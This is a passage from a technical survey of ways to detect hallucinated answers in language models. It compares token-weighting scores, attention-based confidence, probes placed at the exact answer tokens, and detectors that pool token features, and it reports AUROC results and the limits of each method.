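$$\text{EU} = \frac{N}{\sum_{k}(\alpha_k + 1)}, \qquad \text{AU} = -\sum_{k} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr),$$

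where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. EU measures the lack of evidence, and AU measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates. The token's reliability is $1/(\text{AU} \times \text{EU})$. For the two pairs above, AU is almost the same (about 0.68), but EU is 0.050 for the lower pair and 0.033 for the higher one. The reliability is therefore about 29 for the lower pair and 44 for the higher pair, although the probabilities are identical.

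In a medical answer by Llama 2, a comma had high AU and low EU because many other tokens would have fitted. "Chromium", a doubtful recommendation for diabetes patients, was high on both. Only tokens that are high on both count as unreliable. The response score is the average reliability of the $K$ least reliable tokens. This is the top-$k$ rule with a different token score, and it works only if commas no longer fill the top places.

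The theoretical case for reading evidence from logits is weak. Ma and colleagues split the training loss into two parts, one of which penalises large logits. But raising every logit by the same amount leaves the total loss unchanged, so the loss does not tie the overall level of the logits to the amount of evidence. Whether that level is informative has to be tested by experiment.

A third source of information is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head distributes weights over the earlier tokens. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, noticed that a few heads usually put a large weight on the preceding token, but a smaller one when the model makes an error. When Llama-3.1 8B wrongly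 wrote that Henry VIII holds a falcon in a portrait, one such head's weight on the preceding token dropped sharply at "falcon".

Their method, RAUQ, selects the head in each layer that attends most to the preceding token on average. It then computes a confidence $c_t$ for each token from the token's probability $p_t$, the attention weight $a_t$ on the preceding token, and that token's confidence:

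$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_t = \alpha\,p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}.$$

For each middle layer, RAUQ averages $-\log c_t$ over all the tokens in the answer, then takes the highest of these averages. With $\alpha = 1$, it reduces to the mean surprise.

This differs from TokenSAR because attention changes each token's confidence, while every token still counts equally in the average. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used for base models, and a confidence of 0.70 for the preceding token, a token with a probability of 0.90 contributes 0.47 to the sum if the attention weight is 0.80, but 1.23 if the weight is 0.20. An unusual adjective with a probability of 0.05 contributes only 0.78 if the attention weight is 0.80, whereas its plain surprise is 3.00. The formula therefore limits how much an odd word can raise the score. For instruction-tuned models, Vazhentsev and colleagues use an entropy-based signal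 and set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so the token's own signal counts for much more.

### Gains and costs

The table shows how much each method improved on the score it modifies. The gains were measured with different models, questions and graders, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The RAUQ figures are from *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025), which tested RAUQ on six instruction-tuned models.

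| Method | Compared with | Change in AUROC | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenSAR | mean surprise | +0.034 on instruction-tuned models, +0.003 on base models | short questions |
| MARS | mean surprise | +0.049, +0.024 and +0.013 on three question sets | short questions |
| LogTokU | entropy | +0.024 to +0.075 across six models | TruthfulQA |
| Semantic Token Clustering | sequence probability | +0.041, +0.016 and +0.027 on three question sets | short questions |
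| RAUQ | mean surprise | +0.001 to +0.092, average +0.037 | questions, with and without a source passage |

TokenSAR's lead is smaller when it is compared with the better of the two simplest rules, the plain sum and the mean. On the instruction-tuned models, the sum was better, with an AUROC of 0.675 against 0.678 for TokenSAR. On the base models, the mean was better, at 0.712 against 0.715. TokenSAR's weights added 0.003 in both cases. The larger gains reported for the full SAR method come mostly from comparing several sampled answers with each other.

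Cao and colleagues later tested TokenSAR on six models and three question sets, scoring a single greedy answer per question. It did worse than perplexity in 17 of the 18 combinations, tied in the other, and scored 0.02 lower on average. Cao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the answers, whereas Duan and colleagues measured word overlap with a reference, so the difference in grading may explain part of the disagreement between their results.

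Names may explain another part. *HalluEntity* (2025), which studies how well uncertainty scores find false names, gives the example of "Santa Cruz". Deleting either "Santa" or "Cruz" leaves a sentence that still scores as very similar to the original, so both tokens get low weights although the name is informative. This is a serious flaw for trivia questions, where the answer is often a name.

The experiments with MARS support this explanation. On TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B had an AUROC of 0.702 with the mean surprise, 0.725 when MARS weighted tokens separately, and 0.751 when it weighted phrases. About half of the gain came from keeping names together. Giving all of a phrase's importance to its most uncertain token also gave 0.751, the same as sharing it equally among the tokens, but giving it all to the least uncertain token gave 0.699, slightly worse than no weighting. As with "New Haven", the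 later tokens of a name are nearly certain once the model has written the first.

MARS helped least on the longest answers. On 415 medical questions, whose answers often ran to several sentences, its AUROC was 0.629, against 0.624 for the mean. This is surprising because boilerplate should be a bigger problem in longer answers, but the test was small and covered only one model. MARS also added little to semantic entropy, about 0.007 on average, perhaps because grouping answers by meaning already removes some differences in wording.

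The LogTokU results come from a single benchmark, TruthfulQA, on which sampling methods did unusually badly. Semantic entropy scored between 0.49 and 0.63, and length-normalised entropy was below chance on all six models. LogTokU's advantage may therefore not hold on other benchmarks. The comparison with entropy is still informative because it appears to change only the token score and keep the same pooling over the least reliable tokens.

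RAUQ has been tested the most broadly. Vazhentsev and colleagues ran it on twelve datasets, including translation and summarisation, and it usually ranked first or second. Its lead was sometimes small. On summaries by Gemma-2 9B, it beat perplexity by 0.017 PRR, and on summaries by Qwen-2.5 7B, perplexity did better. Hajji and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to maximise AUROC on some of the benchmarks they then reported, which favours RAUQ over perplexity in the table above.

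Hajji and colleagues also tested variants of RAUQ that use different attention weights. Some average attention over all earlier tokens, or over the prompt only, instead of using attention to the preceding token. Others average over all heads, or multiply attention matrices across layers to trace how information flows through the model. The best variant improved on the original by 0.004 to 0.011 AUROC on five models, but on Gemma-2 9B the original did better than any variant listed. The choice of attention weights evidently matters much less than using attention at all.

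The methods also differ in cost and in the access they need:

- **TokenSAR** runs the similarity model once per token. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, this added 9% to 19% to the time needed to answer 3,610 short questions. The cost rises steeply with length, because a longer answer needs more comparisons and each comparison covers more text.
- **MARS** adds one pass through its 110-million-parameter model, about 1.5% of the size of a 7-billion-parameter language model.
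- **Semantic Token Clustering** needs up to 34 minutes to cluster a vocabulary, once per model. Scoring the same 3,610 questions then took 3 to 12 seconds, against 49 to 71 for TokenSAR. It was also far cheaper than Claim-Conditioned Probability, which uses a language-inference model to compare alternatives.
- **LogTokU** needs only arithmetic on logits that the model has already computed.
- **RAUQ** added 0.3% to the running time. The full SAR method, which samples several answers, added 820% in the same comparison.

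TokenSAR and MARS can work with a commercial API that returns the probability of each generated token. The other three methods need logits, token vectors or attention weights, which in practice means running the model oneself.

### Dilution or wording noise

A relevance weight counters dilution by raising the share of the exact answer tokens, and it removes wording noise by lowering the share of words that the model could have chosen differently. In the Hartford example, removing the noise is enough to put the two answers in the right order. If every boilerplate token had zero surprise and the score were still divided by five, the Hartford answer would score 0.021 and the Burlington answer 0.241.

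Dilution would then matter only when comparing answers of different lengths. A 60-token answer containing the doubtful "Burlington" would score 0.020, just below the five-token Hartford answer. Weighting would correct this, and so would summing the surprises instead of averaging them, since the boilerplate would add nothing to the sum.

Semantic Token Clustering gives the clearest estimate of how much removing wording noise helps. Its score multiplies merged probabilities where the baseline multiplies raw ones, and neither divides by length or changes any weight. Merging improved AUROC in all 18 combinations of model and question set, by 0.028 on average. Most answers in these sets are a few words long, and the clusters leave out function words, so merging mainly removes noise in how the model words or spells the answer itself. We can infer little from these results about openings and connectives.

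The MARS experiment with phrases comes closest to testing dilution alone. It compared sharing importance among all the tokens of a name, which dilutes the doubtful token, with concentrating importance on that token. The two versions did equally well with the mean surprise, but concentrating importance gained about 0.01 with an entropy score computed over several sampled answers. Names are short, however, so this does not show how much dilution hurts performance in an answer of several paragraphs.

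RAUQ's gains seem to come from information in the attention weights that the token probabilities lack, rather than from discounting boilerplate. On passages that contradict themselves, RAUQ reached an AUROC of 0.709 for Qwen-2.5 7B, against only 0.504 for perplexity. Reweighting can uncover a signal hidden among boilerplate tokens, but it seems unlikely to produce a gain this large. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that attention weights work poorly alone. Even with RAUQ's choice of heads, a score using only these weights had an average PRR of 0.144, against 0.413 for the complete method.

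### How strong is the evidence against boilerplate?

The case for discounting boilerplate began when Duan and colleagues had a 13-billion-parameter model answer questions about short passages, sorted the tokens by relevance, and added up the surprise in each group. Tokens with low relevance accounted for most of the total. But most tokens have low relevance, so their total would be high even if each were no more surprising than a relevant token. The measurement shows that boilerplate has a large influence on the sum, but not that this influence is harmful. If a model is less sure of its wording when it makes things up, the surprise of boilerplate could even help detect errors. The earlier finding that average surprise was better than the maximum at identifying accurate sentences is consistent with this.

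A direct test would remove punctuation and function words from each answer's score, leave everything else unchanged and compare the AUROC. None of the comparisons published with these methods isolates that step. The closest result comes from *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025), which predicts errors partly from how often short word sequences in the prompt, rather than the answer, occur in the training data. Ignoring function words improved AUROC slightly, and the researchers describe the effect as limited.

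Token-level examples from a trained detector show the problem more clearly. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, trained a small classifier on how each layer updates the hidden states. The classifier normally averages its input over all tokens to score the whole answer, but the researchers also applied it to single tokens. It returns the probability that the text is correct, so low values signal an error.

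| Answer | Output for the content tokens | Output for other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "The Vietnam War draft." (wrong) | Vietnam 0.19, War 0.28, draft 0.17 | The 0.98, full stop 0.99, space 0.03, line break 0.99 |
| "The Cree." (correct) | Cree 0.55 | The 0.54, full stop 0.78, space 0.06, line break 0.99 |

A plain average of these outputs is 0.52 for the wrong answer and 0.58 for the correct one, so the two are hard to tell apart. Averaging only the content tokens gives 0.21 for the wrong answer and 0.55 for the correct one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that token-level detection works for key tokens but is unreliable for frequent, uninformative ones.

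The evidence for this is only three examples, and the third is less clear. In the wrong answer "18.5 hectares", the classifier gave the word "hectares" 0.04 but the digit 8 0.99. The classifier was also trained on averages over whole answers, so its odd outputs for spaces and full stops may come from using it on single tokens. The right output for "The" is also unclear, since the word is neither true nor false. Despite this noise, the classifier that averages over all the tokens had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.84 across three models and four datasets, and beat the other detectors in most of these tests.

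A token with no factual content can still have an informative hidden state. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that models often store information about the context at punctuation marks and function words, and that deleting these tokens from the input consistently lowers performance on tasks that need knowledge or a long context. The experiment does not test error detection, but it suggests that a full stop may be worth discounting when a method reads probabilities and worth keeping when it reads hidden states, because the full stop's hidden state can summarise the sentence before it.

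## Scoring only the tokens that state the answer

Weighting keeps every token in the score but tries to make the unimportant ones count for less. A more drastic option is to find the words that state the answer and score only those. In the earlier pair of 100-token answers, the wrong one contained a date with a probability of 0.10. If the question asked for that date, the wrong answer's score is the date's surprise, 2.30. The correct answer scores 0.05 if its key word has a probability of 0.95, and an odd opening phrase no longer affects the score.

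### Finding the answer tokens

Orgad and colleagues looked for the tokens that would alter the answer's correctness if changed, disregarding anything the model wrote after them. To find these tokens automatically, they used simple rules for questions with a fixed set of possible answers. For open questions, they first searched the response for the reference answer. If it wasn't there, they gave Mistral-7b-instruct the question, the response and a few examples, and asked it to copy out the short answer. They tried up to five times, accepted only text that appeared word for word in the response, and dropped the question if every attempt failed.

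Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, call this method impractical because it requires the correct answer, which a user doesn't have. The objection applies only to a shortcut that Orgad and colleagues took to save computation, which was to search for the reference answer. A model can extract the short answer whether it is right or wrong. Each of Orgad and colleagues' four models extracted answers from its own responses to 1,000 trivia questions, with success rates of 95% to 99%. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* used GPT-4o to extract the answers, and a manual check found 96.62% of the extractions accurate.

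Errors at this rate should have little effect on AUROC. If 4% of answers got scores drawn at random from the rest, an AUROC of 0.85 would fall to about 0.84. Extraction takes an extra model call for every answer, and Orgad and colleagues suggest training a small dedicated extractor for practical use.

The shortcut could still have affected the results. Text search located most of the correct answers, while a model located most of the wrong ones. If the model tends to copy a longer or shorter phrase than the reference answer, the last answer token will differ between right and wrong answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, and a probe could learn that difference. Using the model for every answer would remove this risk.

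### The same detectors with and without the restriction

The experiment covered Mistral-7b, Llama 3 8B and the instruction-tuned version of each. The ten datasets included trivia, film roles, maths problems, pronoun resolution, natural language inference and the sentiment of film reviews. The models could write answers of any length, and the researchers left out refusals.

They ran each detector on the whole response and again on the exact answer tokens only. One detector takes the mean of the written tokens' logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, and another takes the minimum. The minimum resembles the maximum-surprise rule, since both pick out one weakly supported token. The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at a single token, either the last token of the response or the last exact answer token. The table gives the AUROC for the two instruction-tuned models, first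 without and then with the restriction to exact answer tokens. The Winobias dataset contains sentences with two professions and a pronoun, and the model must decide which profession the pronoun refers to.

| Model and dataset | Mean logit | Minimum logit | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.63 → 0.75 | 0.71 → 0.85 |
| Mistral, Winobias | 0.56 → 0.54 | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.82 → 0.92 |
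| Mistral, maths | 0.55 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.74 → 0.92 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.66 → 0.71 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Llama 3, Winobias | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 0.86 → 0.93 |
| Llama 3, maths | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.75 → 0.89 | 0.82 → 0.95 |

Over all 40 combinations of model and dataset, the probe improved in 38, by 0.09 on average. It lost 0.01 and 0.02 on film roles with the two base models. On TriviaQA, it gained 0.14 for Mistral and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for the other three models.

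The last token is also a fairly weak baseline. Orgad and colleagues tried two other fixed positions, the second-to-last token of the response and the last token of the question. In 35 of 40 combinations, the exact answer token beat whichever of the three fixed positions did best, with an average gain of 0.06. Its clearest loss was on language inference with base Mistral, where a probe at the end of the question reached 0.88 and one at the answer reached 0.84.

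The minimum logit was less reliable. Restricting it to the answer tokens raised its AUROC in 26 combinations, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 6. Seven of the eight drops were on tasks where the model picks from a few given options, such as Winobias. But the two instruction-tuned models gained more than 0.3 AUROC on film reviews, which also have a fixed set of answers, so the type of task doesn't fully explain the pattern.

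On Winobias, the minimum logit was close to chance for Mistral with or without the restriction to answer tokens, while the probe at the answer token reached 0.92. So the answer token's hidden state held information that its logit lacked. The logit was probably close to chance because models often follow stereotypes on these sentences, and can be confident when they do, whether or not the stereotype gives the right answer.

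Scores restricted to the answer still need pooling, because most names have several tokens. On TriviaQA, the minimum logit over the answer tokens beat their mean by 0.07 to 0.13 in all four models. The mean probably dilutes the doubt about a name's first token.

### Where the signal appears

The probes' signal is strong just after the question, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and has a smaller rise near the end of the response. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. It can't reflect which answer the model gives, because the hidden state at the end of the question is the same whichever answer is sampled. If the model samples "Hartford" once and "New Haven" the next time, a probe at that position must give both answers the same score.

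A further experiment tested whether the probe at the answer token can tell such answers apart. The researchers sampled 30 answers per question and kept the one that the probe rated most likely to be correct. For Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA, this gave 71% accuracy, compared with 67% for the most frequent answer and 63% for greedy decoding. On maths problems, the figures were 70%, 57% and 55%. With base Mistral on TriviaQA, however, choosing by the probe gave 62%, below the 65% for the most frequent answer.

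The gain was largest on questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. On these TriviaQA questions, Mistral-7b-instruct was right 11% of the time with greedy decoding and 53% with the probe. When asked which Welsh town became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. The probe picked "Blaenavon", whereas token probabilities and agreement among samples would both favour "Caerleon".

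*Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) finds a similar difference between question and answer using another internal signal, a score computed from attention weights. On TriviaQA, the score's AUROC was 0.77 using only the prompt tokens, 0.87 using only the generated tokens, and 0.82 using both. Adding the prompt tokens to the generated ones made detection worse, as we would expect if they dilute the signal.

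The signal may be less concentrated when an answer takes several steps. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on complete responses by Qwen2.5-7B to MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, then tested it on portions of each response, from the first 5% to the whole. The AUROC rose steadily with the portion shown, by 4.9 points in total. If a single token carried the signal, we would expect the AUROC to jump where that token appears, although averaging over responses that state the answer in different places could smooth out the jumps. A later section covers further problems with final answers that follow long reasoning.

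The best token to read within a name depends on whether the detector uses hidden states or output probabilities. For hidden states, Orgad and colleagues found that the last exact answer token worked better than the first, and that the token right after the answer worked about as well as the last. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* examined the entropy of the model's output and found a stronger signal at the first token of a false passage. These results are compatible. If the answer is "New Haven", doubt about which city to name shows in the probabilities at "New", while a probe on the hidden state at "Haven" can use the whole name and the question together.

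### A signal from the question and a signal from the answer

*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* offers a possible explanation for why the answer token matters. In its example, a model asked for the capital of South Carolina writes "It is Columbia, a hub for government...". A probe could detect an error from the relation between question and answer, in this case whether Columbia fits "capital" and "South Carolina". It could also use evidence in the answer alone, such as how the model represents a name it has seldom encountered. The researchers call the first signal question-anchored and the second answer-anchored.

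They separated the two by attention knockout. For each answer, they blocked all later tokens from attending to the question's key words, in every layer up to the one the probe read. If this flipped the probe's prediction between "correct" and "wrong", they classed the example as question-anchored, and otherwise as answer-anchored. They tested 12 models on four sets of factual questions. The models ranged from Llama-3.2-1B to Llama-3-70B and included the reasoning models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

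The probe's output changed a lot in one group and hardly at all in the other. This difference is partly due to how the researchers defined the groups, since they sorted the examples by whether the prediction changed. But blocking randomly chosen question words had little effect on either group, which suggests that the key words matter.

Two further tests used interventions that played no part in the sorting:

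- **Token patching.** The researchers took questions that the model had answered correctly and replaced the subject with one from another question. If "South Carolina" becomes "Ohio", the answer "Columbia" is now wrong. The probe's prediction flipped much more often for question-anchored examples than for answer-anchored ones.
- **Answer-only input.** They removed the question and ran the model on its answer alone. The probe's output shifted substantially for question-anchored examples and stayed almost the same for the others.

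These tests make the distinction more convincing, but some of the difference could have a simpler cause. If the probe is nearly undecided about an example, almost any disturbance can flip its prediction, and such examples are more likely to end up in the question-anchored group.

Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to concern well-known people and places, while answer-anchored ones more often concerned obscure subjects. The researchers conclude that the probe's signal comes from the answer's link to the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and from patterns in the answer when it doesn't.

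The researchers repeated the knockout at the final token of the response and at the token just before the answer, to check that the result didn't depend on reading the exact answer token. They also tried two kinds of internal vector, one from the attention part of each layer and one from the part after it. The same split appeared every time. This makes the two signals more credible, but they explain the peak at the answer token less well, because both also appear at other tokens. The model hasn't yet written the name at the token before the answer, so whatever survives the knockout there must come from earlier wording, from question words that the researchers left unblocked, or from the model's preparation for the next token.

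The best evidence for reading uncertainty at the answer tokens comes from a detector that strengthens or weakens their attention to the key question words, depending on which of two signals an example seems to use. For Llama-3-8B, the average AUROC over the four datasets was 0.80 for an ordinary probe at the last exact answer token, 0.83 for a combination of two probes, one trained for each signal, and 0.86 with the adjusted attention. The connection between answer and question seems to carry useful information at these tokens, but the attention method also has extra trained parameters, which may account for part of its lead.

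### Simpler rules on newer models

Two studies from 2026 tried to get the benefit of answer tokens without an extraction model. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, read the first token of the answer that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy $H$. The confidence score is

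$$1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}.$$

If one token has all the probability, the score is 1. If two tokens share it equally, the score is 0.85.

The tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B, with 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, against 0.793 for the share of ten sampled answers that agreed in meaning with the greedy answer. The difference was statistically significant in three of the six combinations of model and dataset. Adding the agreement score to the first-token score raised AUROC by only 0.021, so the first-token score already captured most of the useful information in the samples, with about an eleventh of the generation compute.

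This worked because the answers were short. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford", the rule would select "The", which is neither punctuation nor a standard opening. The results show that one well-chosen token can match sampling on short factual answers. They don't show that it beats a score over the whole answer, because Gabriel and Wang left out sequence probability as a baseline. Gabriel and Wang also warn that the score can't be expected to catch confident errors.

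Wang and colleagues instead place the probe at the end of the first sentence, reasoning that models usually state the answer early. On average over the datasets, probing there worked better than probing the last token for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Cutting the text off after the first sentence also improved every other detector they tried, including those based on sampling.

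Llama gained much more than Mistral, probably because its responses were longer. The researchers stopped generation at 30 tokens for questions. Mistral usually finished after one sentence, but Llama often continued until the limit. When asked where in Missouri a radio station is, Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains", then repeated itself until the text broke off at "located in the Ozark Mountains of". The last token of such a response is a poor place to read uncertainty, so much of the gain may come from avoiding the excess text rather than from reading closer to the answer.

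Orgad and colleagues' central comparison used the same probe at the exact answer token and at the last token, and none of these studies repeats it on a newer model. The later results are consistent with theirs, but the evidence for the size of the gain still comes mainly from four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Answers without one clear span

Some wrong answers contain no span to score. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* used GPT-4o to extract answers, with instructions that include a question about which Swedish actress won an Oscar for *Murder on the Orient Express*. The sample response is that no Swedish actress did, which is false, since Ingrid Bergman won it. The extractor's correct output is still "NO ANSWER", and the study leaves such cases out, as Orgad and colleagues also did. A deployed detector would have to score them another way, so published results may overstate how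 well the method works on everything a model writes.

Other responses state two answers. Wang and colleagues give an example in which Llama was asked whether two film-makers had the same nationality. It began with "No", explained that both were American, and ended with "So the answer is yes". An extractor must select one answer, and a rule that takes the answer from the first sentence would select "No", which the model later contradicted.

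The definition also ignores errors elsewhere in the response. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, the largest city in the state", the exact answer is correct, but the description is false because Bridgeport is larger. A detector that uses only "Hartford" should classify the response as correct. This is suitable for grading quiz answers, but less suitable for a user who reads the whole sentence.

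The problem grows with the number of facts in the answer. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) argues that weighting methods designed for short factual answers don't scale to several sentences, where the correctness of the response doesn't depend on any small group of tokens. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models that take images as well as text, gives the same reason why token-level scores do worse on long answers. A biography needs a separate score for each claim, which a later section covers. *IUQ* (2026) uses answer tokens to score each claim, by obtaining short answers about it and reading their probabilities.

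### Probes that fail on other tasks

A probe needs examples marked right or wrong, so its practical value depends on whether it works on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. The transferred probes rarely beat the minimum logit over the exact answer tokens, which needs no training. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, but the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so a probe that ranked answers in reverse also counted as a success. Transfer worked better between tasks that need similar skills, such as TriviaQA and film roles.

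Later work mostly supports this. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining several probes didn't make them transfer reliably. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion about common probing methods after testing 16 open models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that transfer gets much worse when a task requires even a few steps of computation. Transfer works better within one skill. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes trained on simple sums detected arithmetic errors inside written solutions to word problems with up to 85% accuracy.

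Larger models may be an exception. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested probes on six topics and found that they transferred to none with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is too low a threshold to show that the probes would be useful.

A probe that transfers successfully may still have learned something other than correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this at the final answer token with four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, Lu sampled eight answers, picked one correct and one wrong, and asked the same model in a separate turn whether each was correct. The important cases are those where the model confidently rejected a correct answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one.

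Lu built a simple detector from the difference between the average hidden states of correct and wrong answers, using either maths problems or film roles, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the detector ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. The part of the signal that transferred followed the model's judgement rather than the truth. Lu chose these cases because judgement and truth conflicted, so they don't show how often such a detector would fail in ordinary use. But they suggest that a detector moved to a new task could miss the errors that the model would confirm if asked, which are the ones a user most needs to catch.

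## Training a detector to choose and pool tokens

Scoring only the answer tokens requires finding them first, usually with an extra model call, and weighting schemes need a rule for which words matter. A detector that receives the hidden states or probabilities of every token can instead learn from graded answers which tokens to use and how to combine them. This is difficult because graders usually mark a whole answer as right or wrong. For example, a grade of "wrong" for "The capital of Connecticut is New Haven" doesn't identify "New Haven" as the error.

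### One label for many tokens

Researchers call this problem multiple instance learning. Each training example is a bag of instances, and only the bag has a label. Here the bag is an answer and the instances are its tokens. The usual assumption is that a bag is positive exactly when it contains at least one positive instance. This means that a wrong answer has at least one token that indicates the error, and a correct answer has none.

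A detector can learn which tokens indicate errors by comparing many answers. Words such as "the" and "capital" appear in right and wrong answers alike, so high scores for them would cause false alarms. A pattern in the hidden states that appears only in wrong answers can get a high score without causing false alarms.

The assumption is only roughly true. A grader may accept an answer that gets the main point right but a detail wrong. A full stop's hidden state can also summarise the sentence before it, so the token that reveals an error may not be the wrong word itself.

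A detector can score every token and then pool the scores, or it can pool the tokens' features and then compute one score. A feature is a number that the detector calculates from a token's hidden state. The table shows two invented answers, each with two tokens and two features per token. In this example, one feature responds to unfamiliar names, the other responds to a mismatch with the question, and a score is the sum of the features.

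| | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the first token | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Features of the second token | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| Maximum of the token scores | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of the token scores | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mean of each feature, then the sum | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Maximum of each feature, then the sum | 5 | 3 |

Only the last rule separates the answers, because it combines the unfamiliar name at one token with the mismatch at another. With the mean, pooling before scoring gives the same result as pooling after, as long as the score is a weighted sum of the features.

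### Scoring tokens before pooling

*Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (Niu, Haddadi and Pang, 2025) introduces a detector called HaMI, a small two-layer network that scores each token from its hidden state. The response score is the average of the $k$ highest token scores, where $k$ is a tenth of the answer's length in tokens, rounded down, plus one. Answers shorter than ten tokens therefore get their highest token score, and a 45-token answer gets the average of its top five.

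Training compares wrong answers with correct ones. If $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{correct}}$ are their response scores, the main part of the training loss is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}} + \bar{s}_{\text{correct}}.$$

With scores of 0.7 and 0.4, the loss is 0.7. Training reduces it by raising the top scores in the wrong answer and lowering those in the correct one. This part of the loss depends only on the top-scoring tokens, but which tokens those are changes as the detector improves. A second part penalises large differences between neighbouring tokens' scores. In an example from Niu and colleagues, the highest scores fall on or near the words that state the answer.

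HaMI also has an optional step that samples answers and multiplies every hidden state by 1 plus the share of them that agree in meaning with the answer in question.

Without sampling, HaMI beat a well-known probe on the last token in all twelve combinations of three models and four question sets, by 0.023 AUROC on average. More than half of the total gain across the twelve came from two combinations with Llama 3.3 70B, where the gains were 0.093 and 0.065. Each test set had only about 400 questions, so several of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

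A further comparison on four combinations suggests that sampling matters more than choosing tokens. Adding agreement among samples raised HaMI's AUROC by 0.033 on average, while letting HaMI choose tokens instead of always reading the last one raised it by 0.018. Always reading the first generated token scored 0.049 lower than letting HaMI choose, a modest loss given that the model has barely started its answer. But these fixed-position versions appear to include the agreement step too, since the last-token version scored above HaMI without sampling. The first-token result therefore doesn't show how well a detector could do before the model answers, because measuring agreement requires complete answers.

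### Pooling features before scoring

The detector in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* computes 256 features for each token and keeps the highest value of each feature across the answer. If $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state of token $i$, and $W_j$ and $w_j$ are learned weights, then

$$u_{ij} = \max(0,\; W_j \cdot \mathbf{h}_i), \qquad v_j = \max_i u_{ij}, \qquad z = \sum_j w_j v_j.$$

A higher $z$ means the answer is more likely to be wrong. The mean-pooling version is the same except that it averages over $i$ instead of taking the maximum.

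The researchers tested both on three models and four sets of short questions, with median answer lengths of 4 to 33 tokens. They also used LongFact++, a set of model-written answers of about 740 tokens, and counted an answer there as wrong if at least 10% of its checked names and other entities lacked support. The table gives AUROC, with the first column averaged over the twelve combinations of model and question set.

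| Detector | Short answers | LongFact++, Llama 3.1 8B | LongFact++, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.854 | 0.623 | 0.633 |
| HaMI without sampling | 0.857 | 0.711 | 0.665 |
| HaMI with sampling | 0.883 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Learned selection of top tokens | 0.857 | 0.751 | 0.722 |
| Attention pooling | 0.868 | 0.769 | 0.732 |
| Log-sum-exp of token scores | 0.877 | 0.784 | 0.752 |
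| Mean of each feature | 0.869 | 0.759 | 0.739 |
| Maximum of each feature | 0.888 | 0.783 | 0.739 |

On short answers, the maximum beat the mean in all twelve combinations. The average lead was 0.015 to 0.021, depending on the model, and in eleven combinations it was too large for the choice of test questions to explain. GPT-5 mini graded the answers. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 regraded a sample of the test answers, the lead on that sample shrank from 0.015 to 0.010, or to 0.013 when Claude could search the web.

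On long answers, the maximum beat the mean by 0.024 for the 8B model (95% interval 0.014 to 0.034), but the two tied for the 70B model (−0.007 to 0.009). The choice between them mattered far less than pooling at all, since even the mean beat the last-token probe by more than 0.10 on both models.

The grading of LongFact++ may have reduced the maximum's advantage. Half of the answers had no more than about 13 or 14 checked entities. With 13, an answer with one false entity (8%) still counts as correct, but an answer with two counts as wrong. This violates the assumption that a correct answer has no token that reveals an error. The maximum may be high because of a single false entity, whereas the mean better measures what share of an answer is false. But the same labels apply to both models, so they can't by themselves explain why the maximum still did better on the 8B model.

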